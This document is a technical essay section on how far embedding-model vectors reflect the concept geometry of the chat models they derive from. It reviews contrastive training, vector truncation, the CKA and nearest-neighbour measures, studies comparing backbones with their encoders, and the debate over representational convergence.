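These training objectives give reason to expect the encoder's and the chat model's representations to differ in geometry, but only measurements on models with open weights can show by how much. An encoder can retain information that its loss does not reward, particularly if it inherited that information and nothing in training conflicts with it. A chat model may well represent the subject of a passage clearly, since the subject helps to predict the words.

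### What changes and what may carry over

The table compares a typical generative language model with the two encoders.

| | Generative model | cpt-text | Gemini Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | GPT-3 | Gemini |
| Attention | Backwards only | Not stated, presumably backwards only | Both directions |
| What the network outputs | A score for every possible next token | The last layer's state at the end marker | The average of the last layer's states, times a new matrix |
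| Training task | Predict the next token | Match neighbouring web texts | Match titles with passages, then queries with answers |
| Final weights | From next-token training, usually with further training for chat | From contrastive training | The average of several contrastive training runs |

The last row matters for attribution because no single training run produced the encoder that customers use. Lee and colleagues trained several versions of it on different mixtures of data, selected some of them partly by hand, and averaged their weights.

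Google's results suggest that much of the knowledge in the starting weights probably survives these changes. Fine-tuning on English data alone raised the encoder's score from 21.22 to 49.34 on a test that matches questions in twenty less-resourced languages, including Assamese, with English passages. English examples cannot have taught the network Assamese, so its knowledge of the language must have come from Gemini or from the web pairs in the first stage. The English training made that knowledge easier to use for search.

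In the same experiments, the network scored 30.55 on 132 multilingual tasks before any contrastive training, 48.89 after the first stage and 68.32 when finished. The low starting score shows that the network's average was at first a poor guide to which texts belong together, at least by the standards of the test. The score does not show that Gemini knew little about the texts, because the network was using two-way attention, which it had not yet been trained to do, and was probably passing its average through a matrix that was still random.

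An encoder can also retain a language model's knowledge without keeping its geometry. For example, it may retain the fact that Dallas is in Texas but place "Dallas" at a different distance from "Austin" than the language model did. The fact and the distance depend on different properties of the weights, and contrastive training adjusts the distances directly.

### Vectors that customers can cut short

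Some features of an encoder's geometry come from decisions about the product. One is that customers can shorten the vectors. Google makes this possible with nested training, which its documentation calls Matryoshka Representation Learning after the Russian dolls. Instead of computing the contrastive loss only on the full vector, training computes it on several beginnings of the vector and adds up the results:

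L(total) = L(first 768 numbers) + L(first 1,536) + L(all 3,072)

The first 768 numbers contribute to all three losses and the last 1,536 to only one, so training concentrates the most useful distinctions at the front of the vector. The paper that OpenAI links to for text-embedding-3 introduced this method. Newer open models also produce vectors of adjustable length. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, a Google encoder that handles text, images, audio and video.

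Shortening an embedding lowers benchmark scores surprisingly little. Google's developer documentation gives Gemini Embedding a score of 68.17 with 1,536 numbers, 67.99 with 768 and 63.31 with 128. But individual distances can change even when the average score is stable. For example, the vectors (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but if a customer keeps only the first two numbers, the vectors become identical and the similarity rises to 1. Two concepts whose embeddings differ mainly in the later numbers can therefore look like near-synonyms in the short version.

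Shortening a vector also changes its magnitude, so the dot product of two shortened vectors no longer equals their cosine similarity. For the two shortened vectors above, the dot product is 0.5 although the cosine similarity is 1. Google's newer encoder rescales shortened vectors automatically, but users of the older one have to do it themselves. A researcher who forgets to rescale them may mistake the resulting arithmetic error for a finding about concepts.

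### One text, several vectors

Google's encoders also take an instruction about the task. The older encoder accepts eight task types, including clustering, question answering and fact verification, so the word "Dallas" can have up to eight vectors. With the newer one, customers write the task into the text, and Google warns them against using the sentence-similarity format for search. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of label in training, putting a short description of the task before each query.

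A chat model's hidden states also depend on the preceding words, but Google trained its encoder to arrange texts differently for different tasks. So none of these arrangements is a neutral baseline, including the one the encoder produces when a request has no task label.

Studies of concepts often use single words as inputs, and the instruction can then make up most of the input. The page for *voyage-4-nano*, a small Voyage AI encoder with public weights, includes code that puts the company's search instruction before a query and then averages the states at every token, including those of the instruction. If each word and the colon count as one token, the instruction takes up eight tokens and "Dallas" one, so eight of the nine states in the average belong to the instruction. Attention runs in both directions, so these eight states can also carry information about Dallas, but the resulting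 vector still does not isolate the state at the word itself.

### Different models with the same geometry

The Voyage 4 series is the clearest case of a company designing the geometry of its embeddings for its customers. MongoDB's *The Voyage 4 Series Now Available* (2026) announced four encoders with compatible vectors, so customers can use one for documents and another for queries. Using a smaller encoder for queries saves money because a company usually processes its documents once but processes new queries continually.

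The four networks differ in design as well as size. According to MongoDB's *MoE & Shared Embedding Spaces* (2026), the largest is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. The other three use all their weights for every token. The smallest has 340 million parameters, nearly half of them in its table of token embeddings. MongoDB nevertheless says that all four map text to "the exact same coordinate system".

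That description comes from the seller and cannot be literally true. The larger models give better search results, so their vectors must differ somewhat from those of the smaller models. But if customers can mix the models and still get good results, the models must place nearly the same texts close together. MongoDB does not explain how it aligned them. It could plausibly have trained the smaller networks to reproduce the largest one's vectors.

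Two models with the same concept geometry do not necessarily process concepts in the same way. Voyage deliberately produced matching geometries in networks with different internal designs. The match shows that the networks had compatible training targets, but it does not show what happens in their intermediate layers.

Voyage AI may have started its smallest model from the weights of Qwen, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model's code uses a two-way version of the Qwen3 architecture, and Voyage thanks Alibaba's Qwen team for the "foundational work" on which the encoder builds. Voyage does not say outright that it started from Qwen's weights. If it did start from them, a customer who follows Anthropic's recommendation and uses this encoder alongside Claude would be studying a model derived from one of Alibaba's.

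## If the encoder began as the chat model, how much of its geometry survives?

The case for crediting an endpoint's vectors to a chat model is strongest when the encoder started from that model's weights. Google comes close to this with Gemini Embedding, but nobody outside the company can compare the encoder with the Gemini model it came from. Among open models, Alibaba started Qwen3-Embedding from the weights of Qwen3, and the encoder KaLM Embedding started from Google's Gemma 3, according to *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026). Anyone with suitable hardware can run the same texts through one of these encoders and the model it started from, and measure how much the geometry has changed.

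### Measuring global and local geometry

Comparing two models' vectors entry by entry would be misleading, because one model's arrangement of texts could be a rotated copy of the other's. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one measure for the overall layout of the vectors and another for each text's closest neighbours.

The measure of overall layout, or global geometry, is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, subtract the average vector from all the vectors, then calculate the dot product of every pair. With N texts, this gives a table of N rows and N columns for each model, however long the vectors are. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, A and B, treated as long lists of numbers:

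CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

A score of 1 means the two layouts are identical except for a rotation, reflection or uniform scaling. Stretching the vectors in only one direction generally lowers the score.

Nearest-neighbour overlap measures how much local geometry two models share. Each text has a list of its k nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in each model. The overlap for that text is the number of texts on both lists divided by the number on at least one, and the final score is the average over all texts. If two lists of ten share six texts, they contain 14 different texts, so the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43.

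CKA can be close to 1 even when the nearest-neighbour overlap is 0. Suppose one model places cat, dog, cow, lorry, van and bus along a line at 0, 1, 3, 20, 21 and 23, and a second model swaps dog with cow and van with bus. The animals are still far from the vehicles, and CKA, which for points on a line is the squared correlation, is 0.97. But every word has a different nearest neighbour on the line (cat's was dog and is now cow), so the overlap for k = 1 is 0. A researcher could use either model to find that animals and vehicles form separate groups, but would reach opposite conclusions about whether a cat is more like a dog or a cow.

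### Encoders from two versions of the same model

Chan and colleagues tested whether models trained to reason make better encoders. They took four open language models and a version of each that had been further trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training favours the attempts that succeed. They turned both versions into encoders with the same contrastive recipe and the same 1.6 million examples. As a control, they added a fifth pair in which the second model had instead been trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

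The table shows how many points the encoder gained or lost when it started from the further-trained version. BRIGHT is a search benchmark whose queries require reasoning.

| Starting model | Further training | Multilingual MTEB | Code MTEB | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | −0.19 | −0.26 | +0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | +0.02 | +0.12 | −0.06 |
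| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | +0.06 | +0.40 | +0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | −0.06 | +0.67 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | Supervised fine-tuning | −12.03 | +0.99 | +0.65 |

Reinforcement learning barely changed the encoders' scores. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 12 points on the multilingual tests, though not on the other two.

Models with equal scores can still differ in geometry, so the researchers also compared the hidden states of two pairs of models in detail. The reinforcement-learning pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a version of it that Nvidia had trained with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time. The supervised pair was the same DeepSeek model and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model DeepSeek had made it from.

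In the reinforcement-learning pair, CKA between the two backbones was high, and CKA between their two encoders was higher still. Chan and colleagues show these results as heat maps, without exact figures, and describe the change as a realignment. In the supervised pair, CKA between the backbones was much lower. They do give figures for nearest-neighbour overlap, averaged over all layers:

| Pair | Models compared | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
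|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The two backbones | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.577 |
| Reinforcement learning | The two encoders | 0.451 | 0.474 | 0.531 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The two backbones | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.132 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The two encoders | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.091 |

An overlap of 0.484 at k = 10 means the two models share about six or seven of an item's ten nearest neighbours, while 0.068 means they share little more than one. Contrastive training brought the global geometries of the reinforcement-learning pair closer together but left the local differences in place.

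The researchers compared the states of single tokens before pooling, using worked solutions to hard mathematics problems. An endpoint returns one pooled vector, often for a single word or a passage of ordinary prose, so the figures for endpoint vectors could be quite different.

The figures also do not show how much of a backbone's geometry its encoder keeps, because Chan and colleagues compared the two backbones with each other and the two encoders with each other, but never a backbone with its own encoder. Both encoders could have changed a lot from their backbones and still ended up similar to each other, since they trained on the same examples with the same loss.

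### Can an encoder hide what makes its backbone different?

The study still matters for attribution. Researchers studying a chat model usually want to know what distinguishes it from other models, perhaps how its training changed how it organises concepts. If differently trained backbones produce similar encoders, the encoders' vectors may not show what distinguishes the chat model.

Chan and colleagues' results allow a partial test. They found the rotation that best maps one model's states onto the other's, then scored from 0 to 1 how closely it pairs each number in one model's states with a single number in the other's. In the reinforcement-learning pair, the score was 0.161 for the backbones and 0.863 for the encoders. The long reinforcement learning had mixed up the model's internal coordinates, and contrastive training largely removed the difference, mostly within the first 200 of 782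 training steps. A linear probe (a simple classifier applied directly to the vectors) for news topics also transferred well from one encoder to the other. From these measures alone, a researcher comparing the two encoders would have little reason to suspect that their backbones had been trained so differently.

About a third of each token's ten nearest neighbours still differ between the two encoders. Some of this difference could come from the reinforcement learning and some from chance in the contrastive training, since two encoders trained from the same backbone with different random seeds would probably also disagree on some neighbours. Chan and colleagues used three seeds for the benchmark scores but do not report how much the neighbours overlap between encoders that differ only in their seed. Without that baseline, we cannot attribute the differences to the backbones.

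Contrastive training does not always make models' coordinates match better, either. In the other three reinforcement-learning pairs, the backbones' coordinates already matched fairly well on the mathematics texts, with scores between 0.81 and 0.99. The encoders matched slightly less well, though for Qwen3-4B the score fell from 0.81 to 0.59. The supervised pair's score stayed low on the same texts, rising only from 0.11 to 0.14, but it rose from 0.22 to 0.71 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects.

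A difference between backbones can therefore be hidden in their encoders on one kind of text and visible on another. Companies usually train chat models with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so both results are relevant to them. Someone with access only to a closed endpoint has one encoder and no backbone to compare it with, so they cannot tell which of the backbone's distinctive features have survived.

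### Backbones compared with their own encoders

In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) studied eight ways of getting text embeddings from GPT-Neo, OPT, LLaMA and Mistral models. Six used contrastive training, and the other two changed only the prompt. For a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia texts, they compared each method's vectors with those the unmodified backbone produced under the same pooling rule.

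They first found the backbone's principal components, the directions that account for most of its vectors, in order of importance. They then measured how far the vectors moved along each direction on average:

vⱼ = average over all texts of (ĥ − h) · uⱼ

Here h is the backbone's vector for a text, ĥ is the encoder's vector for the same text, and uⱼ is the j-th direction. In most of the contrastively trained encoders, by far the largest change was a sharp drop along the first component.

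A shift of this kind can make two geometries look much more different than they are. Two texts with the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, because the large first number dominates both vectors. Subtracting 9 from that number in each gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0, but the distance between the vectors stays 2. CKA would not change, because it subtracts the average vector first.

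If contrastive training did nothing else, the distances between texts would be the same in the encoder as in the backbone, and only the cosine similarities would change. That would help anyone trying to learn about the backbone from the encoder. Nie and colleagues found some support for this view. They multiplied the vectors by the backbone's output table, which normally produces scores for the next token, to see which tokens each vector matched best. For a sentence about the release of a video game, many of the top tokens for the unmodified backbones were uninformative words such as "and" and "the". The encoders' top tokens included "game", "November" and "Nintendo", a company that the sentence doesn't mention. When the researchers manually shifted a GPT-Neo vector along the first component, more meaningful tokens appeared without any training. The backbone had apparently already encoded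 the subject of the text, but a large component common to most texts obscured it.

However, their measure averages signed shifts, so movements in opposite directions cancel out. If training moved half of the texts by +5 along some direction and the other half by −5, the measure would be 0 even though the texts had split into two groups. Contrastive training encourages such movement because it pushes unrelated texts apart. Nie and colleagues also acknowledge that adjusting the first component alone produces worse embeddings than contrastive training does. Some of the other changes must therefore matter, and the average does not show how large they are.

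Model size may matter too. Nie and colleagues did not find the same match with key tokens in most of the older encoders they tried, which have fewer than a billion parameters. They suspect this is partly because training changes the embedding space more in small models. If so, an endpoint that runs a small model would be a particularly poor guide to its backbone.

*Text2Token* (2025) reports a similar change with a different training method, which teaches the model to predict a text's key tokens. After training, the top tokens for the same text changed significantly and included related words that were not in the text. Both results suggest that an encoder's vector can still be read through its backbone's vocabulary while giving much more weight to the text's subject.

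Contrastive training also changes the model's intermediate representations, so the resulting encoder is not just an unchanged chat model with a new final step. In a 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues examined value vectors, which are intermediate results of the attention step. They compared Qwen3 with Qwen3-Embedding, and LLaMA-2 with an encoder built on it. The contrastive loss had applied only to the last layer's output, but embeddings made from the value vectors also improved. After training, they scored within about two points of the usual embeddings, which are made from the last hidden states.

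The backbone's raw geometry may not be worth preserving, at least for search. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes two Romanian-first language models, with 160 million and 560 million parameters. The larger one predicted text better, but before contrastive training its vectors were worse at separating related pairs of texts from unrelated ones. So when an encoder arranges concepts sensibly, some of that arrangement may come from the contrastive training rather than the backbone.

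None of these comparisons includes CKA or neighbour overlap between a backbone and its own encoder. The obvious pairs to test are Qwen3 with Qwen3-Embedding, and Mistral-7B with E5-Mistral, an early encoder of this type. All four models are public, so both measures would be fairly easy to compute.

### What happens between the first layer and the last

In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) followed the same texts, drawn from 30 MTEB tasks, through the layers of 25 embedding models and six base language models. Thirteen of the embedding models are BERT-type, and the other twelve started from generative language models. The relevant comparison here is between those twelve and the six base models.

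At each layer, Jiang and colleagues found the main directions in which the texts' vectors vary. They then measured the angles between one layer's directions and the next layer's, and combined the angles into a single "speed":

speed = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θᵣ²)

On classification tasks, the average speed was 7.7 for the base models and 11.9 for the encoders built on generative models. On retrieval tasks, it was 8.0 and 12.6. The main directions therefore appear to change more from layer to layer in the encoders than in the base models.

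Part of this gap could come from how the measure works. Jiang and colleagues choose r, the number of directions, separately for each model and task, so that the directions cover 95% of the variation in the final layer. More directions mean more angles to add up. If every direction turned by the same angle θ, the speed would be θ√r, so an encoder that needed about 2.4 times as many directions as a base model would show the whole difference on classification even if no direction turned faster. This is plausible because contrastive training tends to spread vectors out. The result would still indicate a change in the final layer's geometry, but not necessarily in how the layers work.

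The encoders and the base models were more alike in how a text's neighbours changed from layer to layer. Jiang and colleagues calculated the neighbour overlap between each layer and the next, then subtracted the average for the first third of the layers from the average for the last third. The difference was +0.144 for the encoders built on generative models, +0.121 for the base models and +0.015 for the BERT-type encoders. In both kinds of generative network, a text's neighbours change less in the later layers. Encoders may inherit this pattern from their backbones. But the measure only compares layers within one model, so two models can show the same pattern with entirely different neighbours.

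These figures are averages over groups of models, most of which are not matched pairs, so some of the difference in speed may come from the models' families, sizes or original training. The figures are consistent with contrastive training reorganising the layers, but they cannot show how much it changed any particular backbone.

### One model that both writes and embeds

Contrastive training can destroy a chat model's ability to write, even in a fairly short run. In *GEM*, Shen and Macdonald (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open chat model, as an encoder for 500 steps using only a contrastive objective. They report that the model "collapses in next-token prediction", producing repetitive text or a mixture of languages.

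A developer can avoid this by training the same weights for both tasks. GritLM, introduced in *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024), learns from embedding and chat examples together. In Nie and colleagues' comparison, its vectors moved slightly up along the first component, while those of the other contrastively trained encoders moved sharply down. Nie and colleagues suggest that this is because GritLM continued to train on next-token prediction.

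GritLM uses the same weights to write answers and to produce embeddings, but it attends in both directions when it embeds a text and only to earlier tokens when it writes. This gives the same text different hidden states in the two modes, so a finding about GritLM's embeddings does not automatically apply to the states behind its answers.

How much the type of attention matters depends on the model. *LLM2Vec* (2024) compared the hidden states that the same weights produce under one-way and two-way attention, without further training. Based on its results for several versions of Mistral-7B, the paper suggests that the model's developers had already trained it with some form of two-way attention. GritLM's backbone is a Mistral-7B model, so the switch may disturb its states less than those of other models. This is a good reason to measure the effect in each model rather than assume it.

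Shen and Macdonald's model, GEM, avoids the switch. Given a search query, it first writes what the user probably wants and what a relevant document would contain. The software then adds a special marker to the end and uses the last layer's hidden state at that marker as the embedding. Tokens never attend to later tokens at any stage. Because the last step reuses the intermediate results that the model stored while writing, producing the embedding takes about as much computation as processing one more token.

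Training GEM on both tasks preserved its ability to write but slightly lowered its search quality. The table compares it with its backbone on writing tasks and with the encoder-only version on BRIGHT. On BRIGHT, the encoder-only version used GEM's written reasoning because it could no longer write its own.

| Test | GEM | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 84.3 | 86.4, backbone |
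| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.1 | 76.9, backbone |
| Writing Python code (HumanEval) | 89.6 | 91.5, backbone |
| Search that requires reasoning (BRIGHT) | 29.1 | 30.0, encoder-only version |

If GEM's embeddings place two queries close together, a researcher can attribute this to GEM, and specifically to its last-layer state at the marker, after the model's reasoning. It would be a mistake to attribute it to GEM's backbone, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, because the joint training changed the weights. The scores show that GEM still writes about as well as the backbone, but two models can perform equally well with different internal geometries.

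The embedding also cannot explain the text that GEM has written. The marker comes after that text and attention runs only backwards, so changing the state at the marker would not change the text. In the strict sense, which requires a representation to affect the model's output, the embedding represents the query for the search system that uses it but not for the text GEM has already written. The embedding reflects that text as well as the query, so GEM's embedding of "Dallas" would partly be an embedding of whatever it had just written about Dallas. When Shen and Macdonald turned off the reasoning step, GEM's score on BRIGHT fell from 29.1 to 21.0.

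An embedding's geometry can be attributed to the chat model most soundly when the model's weights are unchanged. Two of the methods that Nie and colleagues studied give the model a sentence, ask for its meaning "in one word", and use the hidden state at the last position as the embedding. The model would choose its next word from this state, so the state affects the output. Findings about the embedding therefore apply to the model, but only for that prompt.

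*PromptEmbedder* (2026) describes a compromise called soft prompting, in which the developer leaves the backbone unchanged but adds trained vectors in front of the text to steer the model towards useful embeddings. The original weights produce the resulting states, but from an input that no chat user could type.

Providers have a commercial reason not to sell embeddings of this kind. The same paper notes that methods that use ordinary prompts and no training perform substantially worse than trained encoders. Even limiting the training can lower performance. When Chan and colleagues froze the DeepSeek model's weights and trained only a small set of added ones, it scored 42.5 on multilingual MTEB, compared with 46.2 when they trained the whole network.

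## Do language models converge so far that any encoder can stand in for a chat model?

Shared starting weights are one reason to expect an encoder to resemble a chat model. Another is that strong models may come to represent the world in much the same way, whatever weights they started from. If they do, any good encoder would approximate the concept geometry of any good chat model, and it would hardly matter that OpenAI has not explained where its encoders came from.

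### Reasons to expect convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and models that learn from either should recover more of the same world as they improve.

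Their main measure is the share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common. They first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on many other visual tasks tended to share more neighbours with each other than weak models did.

They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures nearest to it in the vision model and the other captions nearest to its caption in the language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Language models that matched better also scored higher on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

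The evidence closest to concept geometry concerns colours, a small set of concepts. Huh and colleagues found that an encoder trained with a contrastive objective and a model trained to predict words both arrange colours roughly as human perception does. Statistics on which colours occur together in photographs gave roughly the same arrangement.

Huh and colleagues suggest several causes. A model that must handle many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and deep networks favour simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised contrastive learner with enough data. For two observations a and b, the dot product of their vectors approaches

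f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Suppose "Austin" and "Texas" each appear in 1% of passages. By chance, both would appear in 0.01% of passages. If both actually appear in 0.1%, the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is 2.3. Two contrastive learners trained on data with the same pattern of co-occurrence should therefore learn the same similarities, even if one is trained on pictures and the other on text.

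The same formula suggests that an encoder and a chat model might differ because the similarities depend on what occurs together in training. An encoder's paired texts differ from the token sequences that a chat model learns to continue, so even two ideal learners could end up with different similarities.

Huh and colleagues list further limits. Models with access to different information cannot converge completely, which matters for an encoder whose knowledge stops in September 2021. Systems built for a special purpose may not converge either. Agreement between language and vision models rose with capability but reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

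### Translating vectors without paired texts

Text encoders can agree much more closely. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, a program that translates one encoder's vectors into another's without access to the same text encoded by both.

The program converts both sets of vectors into a shared intermediate space and then into the target encoder's space. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that the second network misclassifies as genuine. This alone could match a vector to the wrong text, so training also requires that a vector stay close to the original when translated to the other encoder's space and back, and that similarities between pairs of texts stay much the same after translation. Each encoder embedded a million short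 texts from a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, with no overlap between the two sets.

Jha and colleagues tested each translated vector by checking whether its nearest neighbor in the target space was the vector of the right text. They used 8,192 candidates for the Wikipedia texts and the medical records, and 800 for the tweets. The table shows two pairs of encoders. Stella and GTE are both built on BERT. In the other pair, GTR is built on T5 and E5 on BERT.

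| Translation | Test texts | Average cosine similarity to the right vector | Right vector is nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stella to GTE | Wikipedia | 0.92 | 100% |
| Stella to GTE | Medical records | 0.91 | 100% |
| GTR to E5 | Wikipedia | 0.83 | 84% |
| GTR to E5 | Tweets | 0.80 | 53% |
| GTR to E5 | Medical records | 0.82 | 1% |

The GTR results on Wikipedia are impressive because the two encoders' vectors match no better than chance without translation. The Stella results are less impressive, since Stella's vectors matched the right Wikipedia text in GTE's space every time even without translation, presumably because of the shared backbone.

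On medical records, the GTR translations had almost the same average cosine similarity as on Wikipedia, but the right record was nearest only 1% of the time and ranked about 1,414th of 8,192 on average. Medical records resemble one another, so a translated vector can land in roughly the right region and still be closer to hundreds of wrong records. A high cosine similarity does not guarantee that the neighbours are right.

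The method is also unstable. Jha and colleagues repeated the training from 15 random starting points and counted a run as successful if it ranked the right vector first at least 80% of the time. For a pair of related encoders, 14 runs succeeded, but only 3 did for an unrelated pair. Translation to and from CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images, worked less well, with success rates from about 0% to 72%.

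All the models in these experiments are encoders, and Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks "trained with the same objective and modality". A chat model and an encoder both handle text, but they are trained with different objectives. Training a translator from endpoint vectors to a chat model's hidden states would also require a large sample of those hidden states. For one pair of encoders, the success rate fell from 92% to 1% when the translator was trained on only 10,000 vectors from one of them.

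### Commercial endpoints and linear maps

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, sent the same texts to several companies' embedding services and calculated CKA, the measure of shared global geometry. The scores ranged from 0.595 to 0.881.

They then asked whether one company's vectors could replace another's in a classifier. They trained a simple classifier on one encoder's vectors, and learned a linear map that converted the second encoder's vectors into the first one's space:

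new vector = old vector × W + b

The map could adjust only the matrix W and the vector b, and the classifier stayed fixed. The classifier correctly identified whether a film review was positive 94.5% of the time with Google's vectors and 93.1% with converted OpenAI vectors. In the same test on types of question, accuracy fell from 97.0% with Cohere's vectors to 91.2% with converted Google vectors, so the error rate almost tripled.

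Part of this success comes from the texts used to learn the map. Gorbett and Jana used texts from the task in their first experiment and unrelated texts, such as Wikipedia articles and film reviews, in a second. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier built for Google's vectors.

| Task | Google's own vectors | OpenAI's vectors, map learned on the task's texts | OpenAI's vectors, map learned on unrelated texts |
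|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 92.6% | 91.6% | 85.9% |
| Question types (6 classes) | 95.4% | 94.0% | 57.6% |
| Encyclopaedia topics (14 classes) | 98.9% | 98.6% | 53.5% |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relation between two models' vectors depends little on the task. The news results support this, and all the scores in the last column are well above chance. But scores on the other two tasks fell by around 40 percentage points, so a map that works for one kind of text may work poorly for another. Adding 128 examples from the encyclopaedia task raised that task's score to 94.1%.

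An appendix gives a much worse result for a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The accuracy of a classifier built for OpenAI's vectors fell from 87.9% to 61.3% when Qwen's vectors replaced them. However, the paper elsewhere reports accuracies of 59.1% and 62.4% for OpenAI's own vectors on this task, so the 87.9% may be a mistake and the drop may not be real.

Even a perfect linear map between two encoders would not show that they have the same concept geometry, because a linear map can stretch some directions more than others. Suppose one encoder places three concepts at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second is closest to the first. If the map multiplies every first coordinate by 4, the second concept moves to (4, 0) and the third is now closest to the first. A classifier may work equally well in both spaces, but a researcher would draw different conclusions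 about which concepts are most alike.

### Where generative models agree

Gorbett and Jana's experiments on open chat models bear more directly on the question of attribution. They ran a text through one model, converted the model's last hidden state with a linear map, and used another model's output table to choose the next token. Some pairs produced coherent text. AI judges gave the better pairs about 4 to 4.7 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.5 to 7 for large models working alone.

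Success depended heavily on the tokenizers. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the writing correlated at 0.898 with the share of tokens that matched when both tokenizers split the same text. Pairs that combined Google's Gemma with another company's model failed.

For one pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, the experiment was repeated at different depths, using 100 multiple-choice questions. On their own, Qwen answered 70% of the questions correctly and Llama answered 58%.

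| Depth of the hidden state | Qwen's states, Llama's output table | Llama's states, Qwen's output table |
|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | 0% | 0% |
| About half | 0% | 0% |
| About three quarters | 0% | 0% |
| Second-last layer | 67% | 0% |
| Last layer | 70% | 58% |

Each hybrid did as well as the model that supplied its states when those states came from the last layer, but states from earlier layers produced fragments of rare words. Gorbett and Jana take this as evidence that the models share an output space but not their internal reasoning.

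The result for the last layer is convincing for this pair, but the zeros are harder to interpret. The map converted a middle-layer state of one model into a middle-layer state of the other, and the hybrid then applied an output table meant for the last layer. Applying Llama's output table directly to its own middle-layer states might also produce nonsense. A fairer test would pass the converted state through the rest of Llama's layers first. Gorbett and Jana also report that their maps fitted the training examples at the middle layers to machine precision. If that means the converted states were practically identical to the target's own, the zeros must come from the output table. The experiment therefore does not establish whether the two models' middle layers resemble each other.

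On either reading, it gives little support for using encoders as stand-ins for chat models. It found agreement between the states from which two models generate their next token, and that agreement was closest when the models shared most of their tokens. An encoder's last layer serves a different purpose, and the endpoint produces no tokens. Gorbett and Jana compare encoders with encoders and generative models with generative models, but they report no score for an encoder and a chat model.

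### The dispute over how to measure convergence

Some of the apparent convergence may come from the measures themselves. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA can be high for unrelated sets of vectors if the vectors are long and the texts few. For random vectors of length d and a sample of n texts, their analysis implies a chance score of roughly

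CKA by chance ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,024 texts and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this gives a chance score of 0.8. Real hidden states vary mostly along a smaller number of directions, which lowers the chance score, but wider models can still look more alike just because they are wider. Deeper models can also score higher because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so more layers give more chances of a high score.

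Chance is a much smaller problem for neighbour overlap. If each of n texts has k neighbours, the overlap expected by chance is k / (n − 1), whatever the width of the representations. With ten neighbours and 1,024 texts, that is about 0.01. The 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported is far above this, but more than eight of ten neighbours still differ on average.

To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's vectors so that they no longer belonged to the right texts, and recalculated the score 200 times in their controlled tests. They set a threshold τ near the top of the shuffled scores and rescaled the real score s:

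corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. When they reported the best pair of layers, they also took the best pair in each shuffle.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they describe the trend as largely gone. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As capability rose, the paired models' representations became more alike in which items were close together, but not in how far apart the items were. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods, which they regard as a refinement of the original idea.

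Other critics reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Plato to Aristotle* that *Back into Plato's Cave* found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger collections and inferred that models share only coarse structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) instead separates the relations between items from the exact distances between them. It argues that the neighbour results do not settle how to interpret the weaker global scores, because the neighbour and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

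Shi and colleagues reply to all of these studies. They show that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend, because the chance level grows with the number of directions in which a model's states vary. For the first LLaMA models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, at middle depth or at the end, the corrected CKA trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

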